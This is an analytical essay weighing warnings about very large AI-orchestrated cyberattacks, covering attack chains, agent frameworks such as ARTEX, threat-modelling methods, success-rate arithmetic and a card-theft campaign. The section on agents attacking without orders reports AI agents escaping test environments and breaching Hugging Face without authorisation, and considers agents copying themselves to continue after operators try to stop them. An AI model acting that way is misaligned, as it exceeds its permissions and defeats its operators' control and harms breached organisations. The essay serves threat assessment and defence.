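# AI-orchestrated cyberattacks at very large scale: judging the threat and preparing for it

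## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, steal from or damage computer systems without their owner's permission. For decades, skilled people did nearly all the work of finding a weak point, working out how to use it and exploring an unfamiliar network, often over days or weeks. AI models now do part of that work, and in 2026 governments and AI developers began to warn that attacks would soon become much larger and faster.

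The warning has a strong form and a weak one. The strong form is that AI agents, which are models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, could soon attack so many systems at once that defence fails. Hospitals, banks and water companies would be down at the same time, and no incident responders would be free to help them. The weak form is that familiar attacks become cheaper, faster and more numerous, which would also be harmful, particularly to organisations that have so far got away with poor security.

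The two best-known warnings make the weak claim. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) is a three-page appeal to company leaders, signed on 22 June by six officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They wrote that AI "accelerates the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats" and that the timeline for more capable models "is not years, it is months". They did not write that defence would fail, and their advice assumes that it can work: companies should connect fewer systems to the internet, install fixes sooner, replace unsupported software, restrict access, and rehearse for breaches so that they can contain them. The officials conceded that none of these measures is new. Scripps News made a stronger claim in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, telling readers of attacks that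 "could overwhelm the defenses" of governments and businesses. The agencies wrote nothing equivalent. They also cited no classified sources or methods for their forecast, as CyberScoop noted, so outsiders can judge it only by the officials' standing.

The second warning came on 27 August, when more than 100 firms signed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They expect AI-enabled attacks to become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, and they see limited time to strengthen defences. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) listed technology companies, banks, insurers and security vendors among the signatories. Some of these firms sell the defensive tools that the letter recommends, which is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

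There is a fair amount of evidence for the weak form of the claim. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reviewing the year to August 2026, found that AI makes attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute, and at greater scale", according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The trade association techUK adds in its summary of the same review, *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, that no use of AI the NCSC saw in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training body, industrial operators reported that how attackers got in was largely the same as the year before, but that speed, scale and stealth had changed, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026). Survey answers record what staff believe happened, so they carry less weight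 than the NCSC's cases. The NCSC has also written on the subject since its review, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published around the start of December.

A rising number of attacks is poor evidence even for the weak claim, unless someone can show what AI contributed to the rise. Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of a French telecoms group, tracked about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. The Financial Times reported these figures in November 2026, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Orange's researchers found that some of the 2026 attackers may have used AI tools, but that none of the attacks was automated and led by AI. Much of the earlier growth came from digitalisation, more professional criminals and cryptocurrency, which made ransoms easier to collect.

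No such total can establish the strong claim. Suppose that each of 10,000 companies has a 1% chance of a serious intrusion in a given year. That makes about 100 intrusions a year, or two a week. If cheaper attacks raise the number to 1,000, responders face about twenty a week, and many of them will cope badly. Under the strong claim, all 1,000 would happen in the same week, but the total for the year would be the same. Getting from the weak claim to the strong one would require evidence that many attacks can succeed at the same time and reach far enough into organisations' systems to stop them from working, and that defenders, who also have AI, cannot speed up to match.

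### An intrusion from start to finish

The vendor Paubox reported that Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director of the FBI, told a security conference that cyberattacks "still follow basic steps" and that AI has made them much faster. The steps are easiest to follow in an attack on a single company, such as an imaginary dairy with 300 employees, a web shop, a portal where suppliers book deliveries, an office network, and a plant network that runs the pasteurisers and the cold store.

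The attacker begins by finding exposed systems, which anyone can reach from the internet. One is the supplier portal, which a contractor set up in 2019 and nobody at the dairy has thought about since. Forgotten equipment like this matters more than it used to. In the SANS survey, 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as a first way into industrial networks, up from 33% a year earlier.

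The portal has a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses it. The software's maker can repair the flaw with a patch, which each customer then has to install. If attackers use the flaw before the maker has a patch, it is a zero-day, and the dairy has nothing to install. Once the patch is public but some customers haven't installed it, the flaw is an n-day. The dairy's flaw is an n-day because the patch came out three weeks ago and the one person who looks after the servers has been too busy to install it.

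N-days deserve attention because every attacker can learn of the flaw from the published fix, while many organisations are late to install it. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned that AI is shortening the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it. But patching in a hurry can cause harm. US officials blamed rushed software updates for outages in November 2026 that blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries and halted air traffic across the United States, according to Antena 3.

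The attacker can then get in by using the exploit or by phishing, for example by sending a payroll clerk to a fake login page that captures her password. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped the WannaCry virus in 2017, told the Financial Times that most attackers will not spend money on zero-days while phishing gets them in for free. He made an exception for the leading states, which he suspects of stockpiling zero-days for later. The NCSC's figures are consistent with ordinary routes being enough. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service.

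The attacker now has an account that can see delivery slots. The account is of little use until the attacker gains more privileges, for instance by finding an administrator's credentials. With those, the attacker moves through the network, from the portal's server to the office files, then to the backups, and perhaps to a machine that links the office to the plant. Defenders find this hard to spot because a valid login makes it look like an administrator's ordinary work. The last stage is theft or damage. The attacker copies the customer records, or locks the files and demands a ransom, or in the worst case interferes with the pasteurisers.

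This sequence is the attack chain, and the dairy could have broken it at any link, for example by taking the portal offline, demanding a second proof of identity at login, or cutting the connection between office and plant. If each of the five stages succeeds half the time, 1 attempt in 32 reaches the end. An AI tool that made the first stage certain would raise this only to 1 in 16, because the other four stages would still stop the rest. These odds are invented, and real stages are not independent, since a company that forgets a portal has probably neglected other defenses. But the arithmetic shows why a jump in scanning or attempted logins need not bring an equal jump in ruined companies, although the number ruined can still be large if attackers make enough attempts.

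### Agents, frameworks and the people who direct them

A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent uses a software tool, reads the result and chooses its next action, repeating this until it reaches its goal or gives up. An agent framework is the software around one or more models that gives them tools and memory and divides the work.

ARTEX is a real framework that criminals have adopted. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which security staff probe a network with its owner's permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using it since at least August. ARTEX contains no AI model, so its operator connects it to one from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek or another developer, and several agents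 then plan and carry out the work. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* lists nearly the same steps as the dairy case, in the same order: scan a network, find weaknesses, steal credentials and move deeper. Because the framework and the model are separate, controls on only one of them leave a gap. Autumn-27 withdrew the code in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate, and an operator who loses access to one model can connect another.

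People do much more of the work in some attacks than in others. In an AI-assisted attack, people decide each step and use AI for individual tasks. Hutchins thinks this describes most current criminal use of AI, mainly phishing that people plan and run with tools such as ChatGPT.

In an AI-orchestrated attack, AI agents carry out and link most of the steps, while people choose the targets or approve key decisions. The standard example is the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic announced in November 2025. Anthropic reported that its model Claude did 80 to 90% of the work against about 30 targets, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

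In an autonomous attack, no person intervenes between the launch and the result. The best-known example had no criminal behind it. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reported that AI models had escaped test environments and breached several organisations. In one case, about 700 agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to a Washington Post article retold in enikos.gr's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, researchers had instructed the models to find and exploit software flaws but had not foreseen or authorised what the agents did next.

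Some attacks are hard to classify. The same article includes an account by David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, of an attack in which more than 30 agents broke through one company's defences, stole its data and locked its files for ransom, all in 14 minutes. People plainly started the attack and wanted the money. It was still autonomous if nobody intervened during those 14 minutes, and orchestrated if someone approved the ransom demand. The difference didn't matter to the company, but it affects estimates of how many such attacks a small gang could run in parallel.

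### Four meanings of "scale"

People who call an attack large may mean that it had many targets, moved fast, reached deep into the victim's systems, or did a lot of harm. An attack can be unprecedented in one of these ways and ordinary in the others.

The number of targets is the easiest to inflate, because failed attempts can be counted along with successful attacks. In October 2026 attackers used ARTEX to target customers of ConnectWise, a provider of IT management software. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* described the same number as attempted sign-ins. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 that the attackers had compromised, about 7% of the larger figure.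 That is still a serious campaign, and the true total may be higher because investigators may not have found every victim.

A claim about an attack's speed is meaningful only if it states when the timing starts and ends. The FBI's much-quoted figure of "under three hours" covers the time from first targeting to privileged access, which excludes any later theft or damage. It also describes the fastest cases, so the average could be far longer. Kennedy's figure of 14 minutes covers a whole robbery, but of a single company.

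Depth is how far into a victim's systems the attacker gets and what the attacker can do there. The usual example is Stuxnet, the 2009 US and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear programme. It reached the industrial equipment itself, but it took years to prepare, and its makers built a physical copy of the Iranian centrifuge systems to test the virus on. The operation had few targets and was slow, and no AI agent was involved.

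Total harm depends on who the victim is as much as on what the attacker does. Thieves took $6.3 billion from one cryptocurrency platform, Binance, in 2026. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, from October 2025, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote that the costliest cyberattack in history was perhaps NotPetya, at $10 billion, and that most very large attacks cost hundreds of millions. He took this record as a reason for calm. The record is a reasonable starting point, but it comes from years when people carried out attacks by hand, and the strong claim is that those years are a bad guide. Halstead also argued that models might not be capable of the extensive independent action in unfamiliar surroundings that a cyberattack requires. The breach of Hugging Face has since weakened that argument.

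The strong claim would be true only if a single attack were high in number, speed and depth, and did more harm than responders could repair. A record in just one of the three is compatible with the weak claim.

### Robert Lee's objection

Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, thinks that talk of theoretical catastrophes distracts from the crime and warfare that people already conduct with AI's help. The Financial Times contrasted his view with that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Lee told the newspaper that the situation is less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise, and that defenders could win but will not.

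Lee worries mostly about depth. Attacks on factories, power stations and water plants used to take rare expertise and months of expensive planning, and operators often left the equipment weakly protected because it was so hard to attack. Hackers can now use a language model to read the equipment manuals and study past accidents. Lee (2026) also says in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that intruders are already inside some of these systems. His company, Dragos, sells protection against such attacks, so his judgement about priorities needs the same caution as the open letter's. Still, operators seem to share some of his concern. Only 18% of those in the SANS survey were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack.

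It is less clear that talk of catastrophe does the damage Lee fears. The firms that signed the open letter, including Amodei's, asked for patched systems, tighter access controls, and money and staff for hospitals and water utilities, all of which Lee would presumably welcome. The disagreement matters when money or political attention is short. A government that expects the swarm Amodei describes has reason to examine the models first, while one that accepts Lee's account would probably start with the water utilities.

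## Writing down a threat model for a very large attack

Evidence can't settle a claim like "AI could shut down the hospitals" because the claim leaves out who would do this, why and how. A threat model supplies those details in a written account of an attack with six entries: the actor, the actor's aim, the attack chain, the step that now limits the attacker, what AI changes at that step, and the harm. A good threat model also includes a finding that would show it to be false.

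In the imaginary dairy example, the actor is a ransomware gang that wants money, and its attack chain is the one already traced, from the supplier portal to the backups. Suppose that getting in takes an hour, and that a skilled member of the gang then needs two days to explore the unfamiliar network. That exploration is the limiting step. If agents can do it, he can supervise attacks on dozens of firms at once, and each firm loses a week of deliveries. This account is wrong if gangs that use agents still spend days of skilled work on every victim.

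The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes most of this procedure. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It advises developers to begin with the most severe outcomes, using precedents such as NotPetya, and then to write scenarios that name the actor, the flaws exploited, the techniques, the stages and the estimated impact. It also advises them to state their assumptions about the skills and resources the attack requires, look for the steps where AI would help most, and revise the threat model as incident reports come in.

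Someone who starts a threat model from AI developers' safety thresholds will tend to overlook states, and naming the actor first avoids this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members' thresholds mostly concern whether a model helps people with little expertise or can carry out a whole attack by itself. Few of them cover what a highly skilled group would gain, although the Forum concedes that such groups may be able to do the greatest harm.

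### Finding the step where AI saves the attacker most

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's method for finding the limiting step in an attack. They argue that the main danger is AI making it far easier to complete stages that used to be slow, expensive or beyond most attackers, which they call bottlenecks. Defenders also have the best chance of stopping an attack at these stages.

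The method starts from a collection of typical attacks, similar to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. For each stage of each attack, the analyst estimates how much time, labour and specialist knowledge a human attacker would need, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. The analyst then estimates how much AI could reduce each of these, and designs tests for the stages where the reduction could be large.

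How much an AI agent helps a ransomware gang depends on which stage of the attack it takes over. In a made-up example, an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work: 10 to get in, 60 to explore the network, and 30 to negotiate the ransom and launder it. An agent that takes over getting in lets the gang attack only 11% more victims in the same time, while one that takes over the exploring lets it attack two and a half times as many. Even an agent that did both perfectly would raise that only to about 3.3 times, because the 30 hours of negotiating and laundering would remain.

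DeepMind's choice of attacks drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries. These records show what attackers hoped AI would do for them, such as researching known flaws or improving a phishing message, but they are weaker evidence of where it saved them the most. The test results are also out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of 50 challenges and none of the hard ones, and Rodriguez and colleagues judged it incapable of a complete attack. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) stressed that evaluators had often neglected how attackers hide and keep their access, a finding more durable than the test results.

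For the last entry, the harm, there is a simple formula. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply four quantities:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

They applied this to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. In seven of them, the AI of 2025 raised the estimated harm, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise across the scenarios. The estimates are uncertain. Nine experts gave estimates for one scenario, and language models simulating experts gave a larger number. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

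Like any yearly total, the formula is weak for judging very large attacks because it doesn't measure how many victims would be down at once. A threat model for the strong claim also needs an estimate of that number.

### Four precedents, none of which used AI

In November 1988 the Morris worm began copying itself from computer to computer. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, within hours it infected up to 6,000 of the slightly more than 60,000 computers then on the Internet. It kept recopying itself until machines had no capacity left for anything else. University experts cleared it from most sites within two days, and it did no permanent damage, but GAO found that a few changes to the program could have made the damage widespread.

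WannaCry, which also spread by itself, locked files and demanded a ransom in May 2017. Europol's early estimate was 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. Its makers used an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, so they did not need to find a flaw themselves. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, so the victims were organisations that had not installed it. The outbreak slowed when Hutchins registered a web address that the program checked before it ran.

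NotPetya followed six weeks later. The attackers, whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military, hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian firms used. Inside a network, it spread by using stolen login credentials as well as software flaws, so one unpatched machine could bring down hundreds of fully patched ones. The White House's estimate of $10 billion in damage is rough.

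On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and other customers by sending them a faulty update. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, one at a time.

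All four spread through something that many organisations shared. Three used a common operating system or a supplier's update channel to reach victims who had little else in common, and the Morris worm exploited programs that came with a widely used version of Unix. Neither this dependence nor the speed of spread requires AI. In 1988, the Morris worm infected thousands of machines in hours with a fixed set of techniques.

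AI could make it easier to begin a very large attack. WannaCry depended on a leaked exploit and NotPetya on a break-in at a software supplier. Such openings are scarce, but agents that find flaws or explore networks with little effort would make them less so. AI could also let an attack continue where a fixed program would stop because none of its few methods work on a machine. The effect of AI on recovery is harder to judge. If technicians have to visit each computer, the length of an outage depends mainly on the number of technicians and much less on the attacker's tools.

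### Criminals robbing many small victims

This is the scenario with the best-developed economic argument. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, begin with a simple model of what an attack is worth to a criminal:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and developing the exploit

The cost of developing an exploit is mostly skilled labour, and it hardly depends on how many people use the software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. So criminals have looked for flaws in popular programs and then treated every victim alike, for instance by locking all their files and demanding payment. They could also put great effort into one rich target, but they couldn't afford to study a million victims individually.

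Carlini and colleagues argue that language models remove this choice by making such study cheap. In one test, they had a model look for flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions. It reported 54, of which the researchers confirmed 19, three of them serious. The run cost $270, while companies with millions of users pay about $500 on average for a report of a similar flaw. From this comparison, the researchers concluded that such attacks were probably not yet worthwhile for criminals. They expected falling prices to change that, and noted that one small model was already better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in emails, at less than a hundredth of the price.

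Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, build on this. Their attacker is a technically capable criminal who is short of human labour and wants the largest total profit from a great many different victims. Such an attacker can tolerate failure. An attempt is worth making whenever

chance of success × takings from a success > cost of the attempt

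Suppose a successful attack on a small firm earns a criminal $2,000. If each attempt costs $1,000 in skilled labour, half of them have to succeed for the criminal to break even. With an AI agent that costs $10 per attempt, one success in 200 is enough, and even an agent that fails 99% of the time would double the criminal's money.

The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the $10 figure. Carlini and colleagues made the milder point that if 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the potential value. Extending this to a 1% success rate works only if attempts are nearly free, and running the model is only part of their cost. Failed attempts can alert defenders, who block the attacker's servers and warn each other. To make money from a successful attempt, the attacker has to persuade a frightened shop owner to pay and then hide the payment. If a person has to do that for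 each victim, this work becomes the new limit on the attack's scale.

Zhuo and colleagues answer a different objection, that criminals will avoid AI agents because they are unreliable. They reply that phishing kits spread despite being unreliable, and that partial automation is enough to change an attacker's costs. That is a good reason to expect criminals to try agents, but it doesn't show that robbing small victims is profitable. The paper argues for a policy of training hacking agents in closed environments and does not measure criminals' earnings.

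The scenario requires the full cost per victim, including collecting the money, to fall below what a small victim yields. If that happens, the typical victim should get smaller and the number of paying victims should rise faster than the number of criminals. If gangs that have had good agents for a year or two still pursue large companies and collect from a handful at a time, the scenario is wrong, or at least early. Even if it is right, it mostly supports the weak claim, because the economics would lead to many painful losses but give no reason for them to happen at the same time.

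### Mass exploitation of one widely used program

In this scenario, one software flaw gives an attacker access to thousands of organisations. The attacker could be a gang seeking ransoms or a state seeking secrets, and faces two bottlenecks. First, it needs a working exploit, for a zero-day or a recent n-day, while most of the software's customers are still exposed. Second, someone has to use the access. A gang with ten skilled members that breaks into 3,000 networks on a Friday can explore perhaps a few dozen before defenders shut it out of the rest.

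AI could make both breaking in and following up easier, and the follow-up may matter more. Attackers managed mass break-ins without AI, but they harmed far fewer victims than they had access to because people had to follow up each break-in. If agents can do the follow-up, the number of victims harmed will approach the number breached. The October 2026 campaign against ConnectWise customers, in which only a small share of the targets are known to have been compromised, is a useful reference point.

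For this route to the strong claim to work, the exploit must arrive before the patches, agents must be able to get through many dissimilar networks without help, and the software's maker must be unable to shut the attack down centrally. The measure to watch is the share of the organisations entered that are seriously harmed. If it stays low through several campaigns in which the attackers used capable agents, follow-up after entry is still a bottleneck, and this route looks doubtful.

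The economic argument of Carlini and colleagues counts slightly against this scenario. Attackers have concentrated on popular programs, even though these are the best defended, because only a large number of victims would justify the work. If exploits become cheap, criminals can turn to thousands of obscure programs instead. That would be worse for the users of those programs, but it would spread the attacks over many flaws and dates. A state that wants a single large shock would still prefer to attack a popular program.

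### A state holding access for use in a crisis

The state wants to be able to cut power, water or transport when it chooses. After breaking in, which is the easier part, the attacker has to stay hidden for months or years, learn how each operator's equipment works, and be confident that the sabotage will work when it is needed. All of this takes specialists, and their number limits how many operators a state can keep compromised at once.

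Carlini and colleagues thought in 2025 that the models of the time would add little for states, which already have the resources they need. That seems right for an attack on a single target, but it is less convincing for an attack on two hundred, because even a rich state has a limited number of people who understand water treatment and can also move through a network undetected. If agents can maintain the hidden access and read the plant's manuals, each specialist can cover more operators. Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind thought evaluators had neglected the skills of hiding and keeping access. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the challenges on stealth and related skills, compared with about 6% of those on exploiting flaws, though they noted that the stealth tasks typically needed shorter sequences of correct actions.

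Past attacks are a poor guide to this scenario. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explains why with a model of attacks on finance. A profit-seeking attacker avoids the shared systems on which everyone depends, because they are well defended and attacking them brings police attention and retaliation. A state preparing for a crisis is much less deterred by these things. Since most known attackers have been criminals, a long run of bearable incidents reflects criminals' incentives and is weak evidence of what a state could do. This weakens John Halstead's argument that the record is reassuring. But this reasoning may go too far, because the record also includes NotPetya, which a state launched through a shared supplier. It was one of the costliest attacks ever, and it did not bring down a country.

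For this to become a very large attack, the access has to last until the crisis, the sabotage has to work at many sites within a short time, and the state has to be willing to face the consequences, including reprisals. A lack of detected intrusions does not prove that the scenario is wrong, because a successful intruder goes undetected. Thorough searches of operators' networks that turn up few intruders would be better evidence against it, as would exercises in which plants run by hand for a week without serious trouble. A war in which a capable state attempts such an attack and mostly fails would be even stronger evidence.

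### Malicious software that adapts to each network

A worm is a program that spreads by itself. The 1988 and 2017 worms had a few fixed ways to get into the next machine and stopped where those failed. An adaptive worm would use a language model to examine each new network and choose a method that suits it. Carlini and colleagues discuss, but do not test, components of such a program, including malware that rewrites its own code to avoid detection and messages that imitate a victim's style to trick the victim's colleagues.

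Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on how many other machines each infected machine infects. If the average is 0.9, an outbreak that starts with one machine reaches about ten in total and dies out. If it is 1.5, the twentieth round of infection alone adds more than 3,000 victims. A modest improvement in the success rate can therefore turn an outbreak that would have died out into one that grows rapidly, and a forecast that assumes steady growth won't account for this.

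The worm also needs access to an AI model. If it carries the model with it, the victims' machines must be powerful enough to run it, and the extra load may reveal the infection. If it connects to a model elsewhere, whoever runs or hosts that model can stop every copy at once by cutting off access. A large outbreak is plausible only if attackers solve this problem and each copy infects, on average, more than one new machine in varied, defended networks. Experiments in closed cyber ranges could test both conditions. If the average stays below one whenever the networks are varied and defended, the threat is for now no greater than that of an ordinary worm.

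The actor is the hardest entry to fill in. A worm that determines its own path is difficult to aim. NotPetya, for example, spread far beyond Ukraine, including to companies in Russia. A criminal gang has little use for victims it can't collect money from, and a state risks hitting itself and its allies. The remaining candidates are people who want disruption for its own sake, attackers who overestimate their control, and researchers who make a mistake.

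### Agents that attack without anyone ordering it

The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers' frameworks separate deliberate misuse from hazards that arise unintentionally from a model's abilities. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face belongs in the second category. It shows that an attack can happen this way, but how large such an attack could become is still unknown.

The entries are different when there is no criminal. The actor is the agent together with the organisation that runs it, and the aim is whatever task the agent was pursuing when breaking into something seemed useful. The limit is containment, which means what the agent can reach and how soon someone notices and stops it. Skill may not be the limit, since developers deliberately train and test models for hacking. Better AI weakens containment because a more capable agent finds more ways out and because organisations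 give capable agents more access.

We can adapt the formula from Murray and colleagues by replacing the number of criminals with the number of agent runs people start. If one run in 100,000 ends in an unauthorised attack, a company that starts a million runs a month should expect ten attacks a month. Most would presumably be small. For an attack to become very large, the agents would have to continue after their operators tried to stop them, which probably means running on computers the operators do not control. Operators can check their logs to see whether this has happened. If every known case ended when somebody stopped the run, then people's reaction speed limits the worst outcome, and monitoring is the obvious remedy. A case in which agents copied themselves elsewhere and carried on would be a reason to take the strong claim much more seriously.

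### Errors to look for in other people's threat models

Many warnings describe an attacker with no motive for the attack, for example "Criminals will use AI to disable every hospital in the country." A ransomware gang depends on victims who can pay and police who have other priorities, and it would lose both in a national emergency. The outcome is still possible, but it would take a state, a fanatic or an accident. Each has a different limiting step, so a reader who plans for criminals will prepare the wrong defence.

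A second error is to treat a capability as an intention. A test may show that a model can find zero-days, but not who has access to the model, what they want, or whether a lack of zero-days was holding them back. Developers are partly responsible for this mistake because most of them set their thresholds by capability, which the Frontier Model Forum says is easier to measure than risk. With attacks that nobody ordered, the opposite mistake is possible, which is to be reassured because nobody intended harm.

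Another mistake is to describe a worst case without explaining how an attack could cause it. The Forum's advice to start from the most severe outcome makes this tempting, because the writer chooses the outcome before working out how an attacker would reach it. If a threat model includes "AI blacks out the country for a month", it should explain why the blackout would last that long. Either the attack destroys equipment that takes a month to replace, or the attacker keeps getting back in after each repair. If the writer can't say which, the duration is unsupported. Murray and colleagues applied a similar check when choosing their scenarios, and dropped combinations such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.

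A threat model can also easily give the attacker new tools and leave the defender with the old ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explicitly sets the benefit to defenders at zero in its model of AI-enabled harm and presents the total as an upper bound. But the model also treats extra attacks as a fraction of today's number, and the paper notes that fully autonomous attacks could break that assumption. The first simplification makes the estimate too high and the second may make it too low, so readers cannot safely treat it as an upper bound.

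## Estimating how many targets agents could attack, and how fast

A threat model can identify the step that limits an attacker and still leave open whether the attack would reach ten organisations or ten thousand. Murray and colleagues' formula for yearly harm takes the number of attempts as an input. For attacks by agents, a rough version of that number follows from the attacker's money:

attempts = budget ÷ cost per target

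successes = attempts × success rate

An attacker with $10,000 who spends $25 per target can make 400 attempts. If 5% succeed, there will be 20 victims. Halving the cost per target or doubling the success rate would raise that to 40.

The success rate can change abruptly because, as in the dairy example, the chances of success at each step multiply. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated attack with 32 steps. An agent that completes each step 90% of the time would finish about 3% of such attacks. At 95% per step it would finish about 19%, and at 99% about 72%. Going from 90% to 99%, which might look like a modest gain on a test of single skills, therefore multiplies the number of completed attacks by about 20.

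Retries have a similar effect. Suppose the agent has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step and can retry a failed step once with the same odds. Both tries fail in only one of every 400 steps, and the agent completes about 92% of its attacks. By this arithmetic, a mediocre model that retries completes more attacks than an excellent one that stops at the first failure.

### Failures that share a cause

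The figure of 92% is too high for most real networks because it assumes that a retry is independent of the first try. An agent that can't log in because the account requires a second proof of identity will fail again for the same reason. Suppose that half of the 5% failure rate comes from chance errors that a retry can fix, and half from obstacles that block every try. One retry per step then raises the success rate from 19% to about 44%, and even a hundred retries would barely raise it further.

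Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes a real campaign that met this kind of obstacle. A Chinese-speaking attacker's agent found targets and listed their weaknesses automatically, but it at first stalled at the targets' defences when it tried to exploit those weaknesses without help.

Differences between targets can also make the simple estimate too low. Suppose an agent attacks 1,000 companies. It completes each step 90% of the time at 800 of them, and 99.5% of the time at the other 200, which have neglected their security. The average is about 92% per step, which would imply fewer than 70 complete attacks. Calculating the two groups separately gives almost 200, most of them at the companies with neglected security. An average success rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger to any particular organisation.

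A single patch or closed AI account can also end hundreds of attempts at once, and a newly published flaw can make hundreds succeed. The number of successful attacks will therefore vary more between campaigns than if each attempt were independent, so one campaign's success rate is a poor forecast of another's.

### The card thefts that Gambit traced

The most detailed public figures for a campaign of this type come from the security company Gambit, which recovered a server the attacker had been using. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes how the attacker had been running three open-source agent frameworks against hundreds of online retailers since July 2026. One framework looked for flaws, another broke in, and the third directed the campaign and took the attacker's instructions. The attacker wanted payment card details and often planted skimming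 code, which copies them as customers type them into a shop's website.

Between 10 and 15 September the operator launched 105 attack projects and got into at least 27 companies, including a major US airline. Over the whole campaign the operator took more than 600,000 valid card records, all from two companies. Origo's *AI-támadás* (2026), citing the news site BleepingComputer, reports skimming code on at least 119 websites. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) divides these into 19 named victims and more than 100 other sites. Sela's opening summary mentions skimming code at only five companies, so the counts probably cover different periods or apply different standards of proof.

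These are interim findings from Gambit, which sells security. Where Gambit could not check a break-in itself, it relied on the attacker's logs and on the agents' own reports of success, which may be wrong. It confirmed a substantial part of those reports from the stolen data and from skimming code still on live websites. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, did not independently verify the findings.

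The operator paid for AI through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. The account recorded $7,005.71 of spending in the four weeks to 25 August. The operator then continued for three weeks at about twice the daily volume, and Gambit used this to estimate total spending of $12,000 to $18,000. If daily spending also doubled for those three weeks, the total would be about $17,500, so a figure in the lower part of the range would mean the later calls cost less on average. The operator's own records also listed 101 completed scans, in which an agent examined a target in detail. The scans cost $25.46 on average, ranging from $3.13 to $79.31.

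If all the estimated spending had gone on scans at the average price, it would have covered roughly 470 to 710 targets, which agrees with Sela's "hundreds of online retailers". But the 101 recorded scans cost only about $2,600, at most about a fifth of that spending. The rest went, in unknown proportions, on scans missing from that list, on breaking in, or on work inside the victims' systems, so the range is best read as a ceiling.

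ITmedia's *ECサイトを侵害してカード情報60万件超が流出 複数のAIエージェントが役割分担* points out that $25 is not the price of a break-in, although the title of Gambit's report suggests it is. Dividing the whole estimated bill by the 119 sites with skimming code gives $100 to $150 of AI use per site. This figure leaves out the operator's servers and working time, but it may still be too high because the same money also paid for attacks on victims that Gambit hasn't found.

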